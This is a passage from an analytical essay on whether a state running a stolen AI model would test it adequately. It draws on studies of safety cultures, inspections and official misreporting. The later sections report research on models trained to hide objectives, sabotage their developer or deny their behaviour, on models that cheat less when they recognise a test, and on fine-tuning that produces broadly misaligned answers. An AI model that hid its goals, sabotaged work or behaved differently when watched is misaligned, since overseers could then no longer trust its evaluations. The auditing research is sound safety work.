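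Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, reached more hopeful conclusions. From the 1980s they studied organisations that run dangerous technology with very few serious accidents, including air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. On a carrier, jets land about a minute apart on a short, moving deck that also holds fuel and weapons. Many of the crew are barely twenty, and most leave within a few years. By Perrow's reasoning, carriers should have frequent disasters.

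The Berkeley group attributed the carriers' safety record to how the crews work. Commanders treat safety as a main goal, and crews train constantly. Several people watch each important step, so one person's mistake rarely goes unnoticed. The navy has a strict hierarchy, but during flight operations authority moves to whoever knows most about the problem. Even the most junior sailor on deck can stop a landing, and must do so if something looks wrong.

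Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist who worked with Roberts, stressed that such organisations treat small failures as signs of larger ones and reward people who report them. One of his examples is a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson who reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day the sailor received a commendation at a formal ceremony.

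This is good evidence that a state body can pass bad news upwards, even under military discipline. It is less clear that a secret AI programme could do the same. Carrier crews practise thousands of landings and see at once when one goes wrong, whereas a fault in an AI model may stay hidden for months. La Porte also listed knowledgeable outside watchers among the conditions that help keep such organisations reliable, so external scrutiny may be part of the reason for their success.

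In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two schools against each other using the history of American nuclear command. The case seemed to favour high-reliability theory, the more optimistic school, because the armed forces had money, discipline and an enormous stake in safety, and no accident had set off a nuclear explosion or a war. Sagan reasoned that if the theory was right, the records should contain few close calls, and commanders should have learned from each of them.

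Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* documents many close calls with American nuclear weapons. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm for sabotage. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the alarm to ring the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots believed that a war had started, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

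Some safety measures created new dangers. In the 1960s the air force kept a bomber flying near Thule in Greenland, partly to confirm whether an attack had destroyed the early-warning radar there. In 1968 one of these planes crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If a bomb had gone off, the explosion could have looked like the attack the plane was there to report.

Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. He also found that officers had reasons to hide or play down failures, so the organisation learned less than it could have. In his view, the isolation and loyalty that help armed forces train people can also encourage secrecy, contempt for outside experts and cover-ups.

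La Porte replied in 1994 that Sagan had overstated the disagreement, since the Berkeley group had described how some organisations manage to be reliable and had never promised that all could. Close calls are also hard to classify. The episode at Volk Field exposed a fault in the alarm, but the officer on the runway did stop the planes, so either school can cite it as evidence. It bears more clearly on secret operators, because even commanders who would have died in a nuclear war did not find such faults until something went wrong.

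### Surveys of aviators and hospital staff

Researchers also compare organisations by surveying staff about safety climate, meaning how people perceive safety at work, including whether they can report mistakes. In the best-known comparison, the military did better. *Differences in Safety Climate between Hospital Personnel and Naval Aviators* (Gaba, Singer and colleagues, 2003) analysed 23 similar questions from surveys of staff at 15 hospitals and naval aviators from 226 squadrons. Aviators gave answers that suggested the lack of a safety climate 5.6% of the time, compared with 17.5% for hospital staff overall and 20.9% for those in emergency departments, operating rooms and other high-hazard areas.

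A larger comparison from about 2007 had a similar result. Across 14,854 responses from naval aviation and more than 19,000 from American hospitals, safety climate was on average three times better among the aviators, which suggests that military rank does not have to silence people.

Accident figures also support this. PSQH, a magazine on patient safety, reports that the navy had 2,266 major aircraft accidents in 1953, which killed 423 of its aviation personnel. In 2004 it had 30 accidents in the most serious class. The two categories may not match exactly, and better aircraft account for part of the improvement. The navy also has a safety centre, founded in 1951, that collects and publishes information about accidents. A secret operator could collect such information about its own accidents but couldn't publish it.

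Aviators also differ from hospital staff in that they may die from their own carelessness, while a careless surgeon harms a patient. If this explains some of the gap, the surveys support the idea that people take more care when they have a personal stake. But officials who run a stolen AI model from an office are more like the surgeon, since most of the harm from an accident would fall on other people.

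Survey scores may not track real safety very well. *Measuring Safety Climate in Aviation*, a review of 23 studies, found that most had not tested whether their questionnaires could tell safer organisations from less safe ones. A good average score can also hide staff's fear of admitting mistakes, which is the problem that matters most here. In *Patient safety climate in general public hospitals in China*, a survey of 54 hospitals, only 9% of answers overall were problematic, but the figure was 65% on fear of blame and punishment, even though staff thought well of their managers' commitment to safety.

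### Do AI company staff speak up?

The figures on AI companies are much less reliable. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing company shares. The 82% figure deserves little weight as an estimate for the leading labs because the question covered doubts about a product's accuracy and capability as well as its safety, and because people with a grievance are more likely to answer such surveys.

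Better data may come from AIWI, a non-profit that works to protect AI company employees. With Coventry University, it designed an anonymous survey for staff at six leading AI companies about what stops them from speaking up and how their employers handle concerns. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) includes 16 questions for companies about their whistleblowing policies, but companies may not know or admit how staff feel about using those policies.

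Some staff at AI companies may also be reluctant to speak openly. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support ways of slowing automated AI development, had 1,134 signatories from AI companies by 28 July. Nearly a quarter of them, 267, withheld their names, even though Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist had signed. Some may just have wanted privacy. National security professionals also seem more outspoken when nobody can identify them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) notes that its respondents strongly favoured mandatory regulation of AI in anonymous answers, but that few such calls had followed in public.

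AI company staff have some reason to be cautious about speaking out. Kokotajlo, whose forecast about secret projects was discussed earlier, risked nearly $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise never to criticise it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the company backed down after press coverage. The paper adds that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the risks that worry AI researchers are not illegal.

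In January 2026 OpenAI published a policy protecting employees who raise safety concerns. That autumn it fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers denied this and accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, side with the researchers. One of the three had been a contact for an outside evaluator, and another says he was told he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI was enforcing a reasonable rule or punishing people for being candid, and colleagues who are also unsure may say less.

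Yet many people at these companies do speak. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen sources. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, two current employees publicly confirmed parts of it, according to Fortune (2026). In November 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind asked to be released from confidentiality agreements so that they could discuss AI risks (*NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, The A.V. Club). Someone who did any of this in a secret state programme would risk prison or worse. People occasionally leak from secret services, but a tester with a doubtful result from two runs in a hundred is unlikely to take that risk.

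Outside researchers cannot survey a programme they don't know exists. An internal reviewer could, but staff in a team of twelve would know that a few details about their jobs would identify them. Organisations that let researchers in may also have less to hide. The aviators' results therefore show what a military body can achieve, but not how often secret ones achieve it.

### When fear of blame makes officials careful

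Fear of blame can also make officials more careful than the state would like. Weaver's *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (2013) argues that politics dominated by blame tends to end in stalemate. Hood likewise noticed that officials sometimes avoid blame by refusing to provide a service or give advice at all. The director of a secret programme might keep a useful AI model switched off for years, since nobody would be fired for missing an opportunity the state didn't know about.

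A calculation with invented numbers can compare speaking up about a fault with keeping quiet. Suppose that speaking up would do 1 unit of harm to an official's career, such as a delayed promotion, and that being blamed for an accident would do 10. The fault has a 20% chance of causing an accident, and an inquiry would have a 25% chance of tracing the silence to this official. The expected harm from keeping quiet is 0.2 × 0.25 × 10, or 0.5 units, which is less than the harm from speaking up, so the official says nothing.

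Now suppose the official has to sign a statement that the model is safe, and an inquiry would certainly find the signature. The average penalty for keeping quiet is then 2 units, so the official reports the fault. If the penalty were 100 units instead of 10, the official would hold up the model over any fault with more than a 1% chance of causing an accident. In the previous section's example, a state that stood to lose a lot from delay did best to accept a 5% risk, so this official would be too cautious even from the state's point of view.

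Harsh penalties do not help if they also fall on people who report their own mistakes, because they then discourage reporting. In American aviation, pilots send confidential reports to NASA, which cannot punish them, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. A secret operator could adopt a similar rule without telling anyone outside the state.

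Officials who want to avoid blame are therefore more likely to test a model when one named person must approve it, superiors would notice an accident, and a delay would do that person little harm. They are more likely to stay silent when many people share the decision, officials change posts often, or a leader has personally set the deadline. A secret programme may have features of both situations. Its small staff makes it easier to work out who knew about a fault, but its leaders may never hear about harm abroad that nobody traces to them. They would certainly hear if the theft became public. Fear of blame therefore gives officials good reason to test whether the model might expose the programme, and much less reason to test whether it might damage a foreign hospital.

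## Field trials and statistics on outside inspection

Employers have a stake in safety even if nobody inspects them, because when a worker is injured they lose working time and may pay more for insurance. If that stake were enough to make them careful, an inspection should change very little. Economists have tested this on thousands of workplaces.

An inspection can reduce injuries by making an employer fix hazards it had ignored because it bore too little of the cost of injuries, or by revealing hazards that were worth fixing but that the employer had overlooked. In a secret programme, an internal reviewer could help mainly with overlooked hazards.

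### Inspections of dangerous workplaces

From 1996 to 2006 Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety agency, inspected randomly chosen workplaces in dangerous industries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency had not inspected. The study counted injuries from insurance claims instead of employers' own logs, because inspectors often order employers to keep better records, which can make logged injuries rise even when no more workers are hurt.

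After an inspection, firms had 9.4% fewer injuries than the comparison group, and their claims cost 26% less. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period studied. The researchers found no job losses and no effect on whether firms stayed in business, but their estimate for sales was too imprecise to rule out an 8% fall.

The savings matter to the argument from self-interest. Claims cost the average firm in the sample $25,253 a year, so a 26% cut saves about $33,000 over five years. Levine (2012) told a congressional subcommittee that employers and their insurers saved $98,000 to $197,000 per inspection, including costs such as downtime and training replacements. That range depends on an insurer's survey in which 56% of executives said that each dollar of direct costs brought two to five dollars of indirect costs. Even $33,000 is a considerable sum for a firm with 34 employees.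 The researchers did not measure what firms spent on precautions, and insurers kept part of the savings, but some firms had probably overlooked precautions that would have saved them more than they cost.

The study is a little weaker than the word "randomized" in its title suggests. A Department of Labor review rated its evidence moderate because the researchers knew which firms the agency had picked but not the list it had picked them from, so they had to choose comparison firms themselves by matching industry, region and number of employees. The inspected and comparison firms had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes a large error less likely.

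The evidence on federal inspections is less certain. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) concentrates on workplaces with unusually high injury rates, and for years it used a lottery to decide which of them to visit. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used this lottery to estimate that an inspection led to 9% fewer serious injuries over the next five years.

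The preregistered analysis gave a weaker result. It covered 13,251 workplaces, according to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work. Selection for inspection led to 3% fewer injuries that kept people off work over about four years. If inspections did nothing, chance would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time, so the result narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 3% probably understates the effect of an inspection, because OSHA never visited a fifth of the workplaces it had selected and later visited about a quarter of those it had not selected.

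In *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program*, Peto, Hoesly and colleagues (2016) report a separate randomised trial of OSHA's inspections and warning letters at 2,520 worksites. They found no statistically significant change in compliance or safety. They also compared 7,045 worksites on either side of the injury rate that triggered OSHA's attention, and again found no significant effect. They caution that inspections may still have some effect, though probably not one larger than the upper end of their estimates.

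*The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2019) is also a careful comparison of workplaces just above and just below a cutoff in the same federal programme, but it found an improvement. Li and Singleton put the improvement at about 1.6 fewer cases a year per 100 full-time workers in an earlier version.

Norway's labour inspectorate had no more success with home-care workers, whose main health problems include back pain and stress. Garshol's *Effects of the Labor Inspection Authority's regulatory tools on physician-certified sick leave* found that neither inspections nor workshops with inspectors had a significant effect on workers' health or sick leave. An inspector can order a factory to put a guard on a saw, but back pain and stress build up slowly and have many causes. The same may be true of some faults in AI models.

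Where inspections reduced injuries, the reduction was modest, at roughly 3% to 10%. However, the uninspected firms in these studies knew that an inspector might still come, and Levine acknowledges that his method does not capture the effect of this threat. The studies measure what one more visit adds in a country that already has inspectors, laws and courts, so the results may have little bearing on an operator that has never had to expect a visit.

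### Inspectors the operator pays

Many companies hire their own auditors. An auditor may be legally independent of a company but still need its business next year, so an auditor the company can replace provides only partial external scrutiny.

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Most of these plants choose and pay a private firm to do it. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to try a different arrangement. They took all 473 plants subject to private audits in two industrial regions and used a lottery to assign about half of them to the new arrangement.

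In the new scheme, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900, from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a fifth of the measurements without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'. The other plants carried on as before, paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost about 40,000. For 24,000 rupees, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

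The engineers also repeated measurements at some of the plants outside the scheme, and their results differed sharply from those of the usual auditors. For particles in chimney smoke, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, but the engineers found only 19% there. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. Under the new scheme, this share fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

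Some audit firms worked for both groups of plants at the same time. Under the new scheme, these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit, so better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the improvement.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the scheme also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). For one common measure of water pollution, that difference would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The legal limit was 30, and plants whose waste water received no further treatment averaged 191.

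The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the reduction. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punishes violations. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was below 1.5 times the limit. Accurate reports seem to have changed plants' behavior mainly where a bad report could get them shut down.

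The researchers introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, so money probably mattered. The trial lasted only two years, and the engineers might have started to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

Auditors elsewhere also seem to be more lenient with clients who pay them. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit, and when the same person had audited it before. The study was observational, so factories that pay for their own audits may differ in other ways. The findings are still a reason for caution about AI companies' evaluators, whom the companies choose.

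Independence does not guarantee that inspections work, either. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes another trial in Gujarat, in which the state's own inspectors visited a random set of plants twice as often as usual. It reports that these plants became more than twice as likely to be cited but improved their compliance only slightly.

The likely reason is that the extra visits went to plants at random. Inspectors normally use their judgement to choose which plants to visit. They may visit the plants they expect to be dirtiest ten times a year, while half of all plants get less than one visit a year. In simulations based on the trial, Duflo and colleagues found that visits to plants chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as visits to plants chosen at random. An internal reviewer with little experience of AI would lack this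 judgement about where to look.

### What local officials report

A government that checks its own work depends on figures from officials, who may suffer if those figures are unfavorable. Some of the best evidence on how inaccurate such figures can be comes from China.

In 2004 China's central government began to set "death ceilings", yearly limits on accidental deaths in each province. Officials whose province exceeded its ceiling could lose their chance of promotion. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) found that far fewer provinces reported death tolls just above their ceiling than just below it. A drop that sharp suggests that some officials altered the count, although they could also have stayed under the ceiling honestly by closing dangerous sites near the end of the year.

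The ceilings may also have saved lives. Reported deaths fell more in provinces that also tied city officials' careers to safety. The figures come from those same officials, though, and fear of blame can lead an official either to prevent a death or to hide it. The central government sees the same number in both cases, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall was real.

Air pollution is easier to check because a machine can measure it. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) studied Chinese cities' switch to automatic monitors, which gave local officials less opportunity to change the readings. Cities switched on different dates, and the researchers made 654 comparisons of reported pollution just before and just after a switch. Reported concentrations of PM10, small particles that people can inhale, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher.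 If the automatic readings were right, the earlier ones had been about 26% too low.

Greenstone and colleagues found that poorer cities and those with dirtier air had under-reported more before the switch to new instruments. The new instruments might give higher readings than the old ones, but that would not readily explain this pattern. Online searches for face masks and air filters also increased after the switch, so the public had apparently been underestimating the danger.

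These results are evidence both for and against a secret operator's ability to oversee itself. Local officials misled their superiors about harm to China's own people, but the Chinese state installed the monitors and corrected the figures without help from foreign inspectors or courts. The correction may not last. *Strategic Capture Of Monitors* (2026), a study of pollution control in China, describes collusive ties to monitors that formed through purchasing contracts after a reform, followed by under-reporting.

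Research on Chinese companies is closer to the case of a secret operator. *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) compared companies with a former senior official among their top executives to companies without one. Workers at the connected companies died in accidents at two to three times the rate of workers at the others, and the connected companies had few if any safety inspections.

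The connected companies' share prices still fell after fatal accidents, and well-connected executives tended to leave. Fisman and Wang infer that political connections helped companies avoid the cost of safety measures but did not protect them from the consequences of an accident. They call the evidence suggestive, since connected companies may differ from others in ways the data do not show. A secret operator would have even more protection from inspectors, and it too might suffer after an accident.

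### Nuclear plants that became safer under new owners

The best statistical evidence for the self-interest argument comes from American nuclear power. After states began opening their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to companies that earned market prices for their power. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

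Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at reactors that utilities had sold with changes at reactors they had kept. Safety improved after the sales, and the reactors produced more electricity. In a summary for general readers, Hausman wrote more cautiously that safety was no worse and may have improved. Her explanation is that managers in a competitive market have good reason to avoid incidents, because a reactor that shuts down has nothing to sell, whereas a traditional utility could often recover its costs through regulated prices.

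A larger stake therefore seems to have made owners at least as careful as before, and perhaps more careful. The study does not show that the stake could replace inspectors, because the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspected both groups of reactors throughout. Hausman also measured smaller safety problems, since meltdowns are too rare to compare. Owners might take less care of reactors that no longer make much money, and Hausman notes that some ageing American plants may struggle to make a profit.

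A reactor owner's interest overlaps with the public's because a dangerous fault often stops production, but a stolen AI model might damage a foreign network and still do its job for the operator. Hausman's result gives good reason to expect an operator to fix faults that make a model unusable, but much less reason to expect the same for faults that hurt only other people.

French nuclear stations provide evidence against the value of outside monitoring. Bizet (2017) analysed significant safety events at the stations, whose operator, EDF, belonged mostly to the French state. More intensive local monitoring made managers more likely to follow the rules on reporting these events, but it did not affect how much care they took to prevent them. Perhaps self-interest had already made the managers careful, or the local monitors had too little power to make them more so. Honest reporting still has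 some value, because other stations can learn from an event only if they hear about it.

### When self-policing works

Some regulators let companies look for their own violations. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some of these plants had committed to police their own compliance with environmental law, and they examined which plants kept that commitment.

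Plants were more likely to follow through on their commitment to regulate themselves when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor record were less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement. Regulators do not choose at random which plants to watch, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of being watched from other differences between plants.

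The result about threats partly supports those who trust the operator. Some organisations police themselves because they want to do it well, and heavy-handed pressure can lead organisations to make promises they don't intend to keep. But close surveillance by regulators still helped, and a secret operator has no outside regulator to watch it.

California combines self-policing with inspection. Employers must run their own programmes for finding and fixing hazards, and state inspectors check whether they do. *What's so scary about I2P2*, an article in the workplace safety trade magazine ISHN, quotes John Mendeloff, who led a RAND study of the rule. He said the effects were real but not very large, probably because inspectors often read only the employer's written programme.

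Sometimes inspectors investigated further and found that an employer had failed to train workers, deal with hazards or look into the causes of injuries. Injury rates at those workplaces fell by more than 20% over the next two years. Inspectors cited such failures in only about 5% of inspections. Levine told Congress that injury rates tend to come down after a bad year, so part of the fall might have happened anyway. Even so, a reviewer who only reads an operator's safety plan is likely to achieve less than one who checks whether anyone follows it.

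Good safety figures from companies that volunteer for a programme are weak evidence that the programme works. Levine gives the example of an OSHA programme that recognises companies with good safety systems. Its members have far fewer injuries than the average for their industries, but a company must have a below-average injury rate to join and to stay in. If 100 average companies adopted the programme's methods and the methods did nothing, some would still have fewer injuries after two years by luck, and only those could join. The members would then appear to have improved. The same problem would arise if a state published the history of a secret programme that had gone well and kept its failures classified.

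### What carries over to a secret operator

The studies of inspection could measure an effect because injuries and pollution are common and countable. A comparable trial on AI accidents would be close to impossible. Suppose inspection lowered an operator's yearly chance of an accident from 10% to 9.1%, about the same proportional effect as in California. A one-year trial would need about 17,000 operators in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Only a few states are likely to be running stolen models, so no such trial will measure the effect of inspecting them.

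Counting is also a problem for inspectors. Gujarat's engineers could catch a dishonest auditor by taking a second sample from the same chimney and comparing it with the same legal limit. AI testers have no agreed limit for many kinds of misbehaviour. A second team could show that the first had invented its results by running the same tests on the model, but both teams would miss any fault that the tests didn't detect.

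A state could still copy much of what worked in Gujarat without telling anyone abroad. It could assign testers to the programme by lot, pay them from another ministry's budget, and have a separate team repeat some of their tests without warning. Most of the inspectors in these studies worked for a government, so public employees can be effective inspectors. It is less clear whether they can change the behaviour of another part of the same government. OSHA inspects the workplaces of US federal agencies, but Thompson, Hoesly and Patten (2015), in *Administrative Data Research and Analysis Project (ADRA)*, provided only a baseline for judging those inspections. They suggested that a later study might estimate the inspections' effect, because OSHA chooses some of the workplaces at random.

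Even good internal inspectors need superiors who will act on their reports. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, and had done so to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the trial. A secret operator may be an intelligence service that reports directly to the head of government, and an inspector from another ministry would have little power to shut down its computers.

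The superiors must also want to know about the harm. California and Gujarat were protecting their own residents, and China's central government had its own reasons to learn how many people were dying in accidents and how dirty the air was. If a government that runs a stolen model does not want to know about harm abroad, its inspectors will soon learn not to look for it.

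## Experiments on finding hidden faults in AI models

Even if a government wants to know about harm abroad, gives capable testers all the time they ask for and acts on their reports, the argument from self-interest still depends on whether those testers can find the faults that would cause an accident. Researchers have studied this by planting faults in AI models and challenging other people, or other AI models, to find them.

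### Why a model is harder to inspect than a machine

An AI model is harder to inspect than a machine such as a pump. An engineer can check a pump against a specification of the pressure it should hold, and can take it apart to see which piece has worn. AI developers also write down how their models should behave, as Anthropic does in a document it calls Claude's constitution. But no document can list the right action for every situation, and nobody can yet tell from a model's billions of weights whether it will follow the document.

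A model's behaviour also depends on the instructions, documents and tools it is given. A model that behaves well as an office assistant may behave badly halfway through a long task on somebody else's network. If a fault appears in one task in a thousand, a tester who tries 500 tasks has a 61% chance of missing it. After 3,000 tasks without a failure, the tester can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in a thousand, but only for tasks like those in the test. Even then, an operator whose agents complete 100,000 tasks a day could have up to 100 failures a day.

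These calculations assume that the model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. That is a safe assumption about a pump, but many recent AI models can often tell a test from real use, so they may behave differently in the two.

### Auditors and planted faults

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known experiment of this kind, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model the secret aim of getting high scores from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. First they trained it on invented documents about errors in these programs, such as giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of these errors and not to admit its aim. The finished model also exploited errors that had appeared only in the documents, so it had learned a general aim as well as specific tricks.

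Four teams who knew none of this looked for anything worrying. Three could study the weights and search the training data, and all three found the aim, the quickest reportedly in about 90 minutes. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, much as a customer would, and did not find the aim.

No team in the experiment was in the position of a thief that holds the weights but not the training data. Such a thief can study the model's internal activity, which the fourth team could not do, but it cannot search for the documents that described the aim. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* suggests that both kinds of access matter. The company had AI agents replay the game and found that the keys to winning were a search tool for the training data and interpretability tools, which help researchers read a model's internal activity. Even with both,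 a single agent found the aim only 13% of the time. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to the thief's. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. For example, some subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. An AI investigator then examined each model without a tool for searching its training data.

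The investigator identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The most effective tool, which used another AI model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58%. Tools for reading internal activity helped with some models but did worse overall than the best conversational tools. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and were then penalised in training for confessing it. The investigator's success rate on these models averaged 22%, and no tool improved on plain conversation by more than about two percentage points.

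A state could probably do better than these figures suggest, because the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could use the stolen model as the investigator, although it would then depend on the model it was trying to check. On the other hand, the scoring was generous. The investigator made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right, whereas an operator with ten suspicions would have to work out which to believe. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop by themselves during training.

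The investigator sometimes misread the evidence it had. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of test conversations described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery. The investigator also questioned the model about a third as often when it had such summaries.

Experienced people can do much better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher who plays a similar role in the company's real audits, helped by an AI agent, correctly sorted all five within two hours. The agent alone flagged only one saboteur. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but lost them when it summarised thousands of conversations. The researcher found them by reading the conversations with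 the most worrying scores.

This is good evidence for the self-interest argument, since any state could hire an expert for a few hours. But Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide, and the auditor knew to look for sabotage of Anthropic. A thief would have to guess what kind of fault to look for and would have no staff who had audited the model's predecessors.

### Models that recognise a test

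In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 AI models whether records of conversations came from tests or from real use. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, would do so 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among each company's models, the newest did best.

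Recognising a test, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, does not necessarily change a model's behaviour, and its effects have varied between experiments. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models sometimes wrote that they were being tested, with little effect on their behaviour.

Tests can even make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and correct and false descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions. An operator misled in this way might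 reject a usable model, at some loss to itself but without harming anybody.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports a contrary result from a task designed to tempt Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The comparison used a single task, and peralice, who did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative.

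Anthropic's audit of a related model, Claude Mythos 5.2, found signs of the same thing. In 43% of the audit conversations, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gave little indication of whether this made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

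Sometimes a test shows very little. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that when Apollo Research examined early versions of Opus 4.6, their awareness of being tested was so high that Apollo did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. A secret operator's testers might find it hard to report such a result to their director shortly before a deadline.

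Yet a thief who runs a model in secret has some advantages in testing it. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that a model's awareness of being tested matters less if the test uses the same tasks as real work, because any cues that suggest a test will then be present in both. A secret operator can build tests from records of its own operations. These records are more realistic than anything an outsider could invent, but they will contain few examples of the rare emergencies in which a fault would do the most harm.

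The thief can also work on the model's internals. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Anyone who holds the weights can try this, but an outside evaluator who can only exchange messages with the model cannot.

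*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends that testers treat misbehaviour as important evidence of a fault, even if the model's reasoning shows that it thought the situation was a simulation.

### Faults that retraining creates

A thief can also add faults that the stolen model did not have. A state would probably want to retrain the model to make it more obedient or better at tasks the state cares about. Jan Betley and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that even narrow retraining can have broad effects.

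Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. These were 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The journal version, which *Nature* published in January 2026, reports rates of up to 50%.

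The broad misbehaviour did not appear when the requests explained that the insecure code was for a security class, so the examples' apparent purpose mattered. A state might therefore avoid the problem if it openly trains a model to do a security job, but it might still cause it by training on carelessly collected examples.

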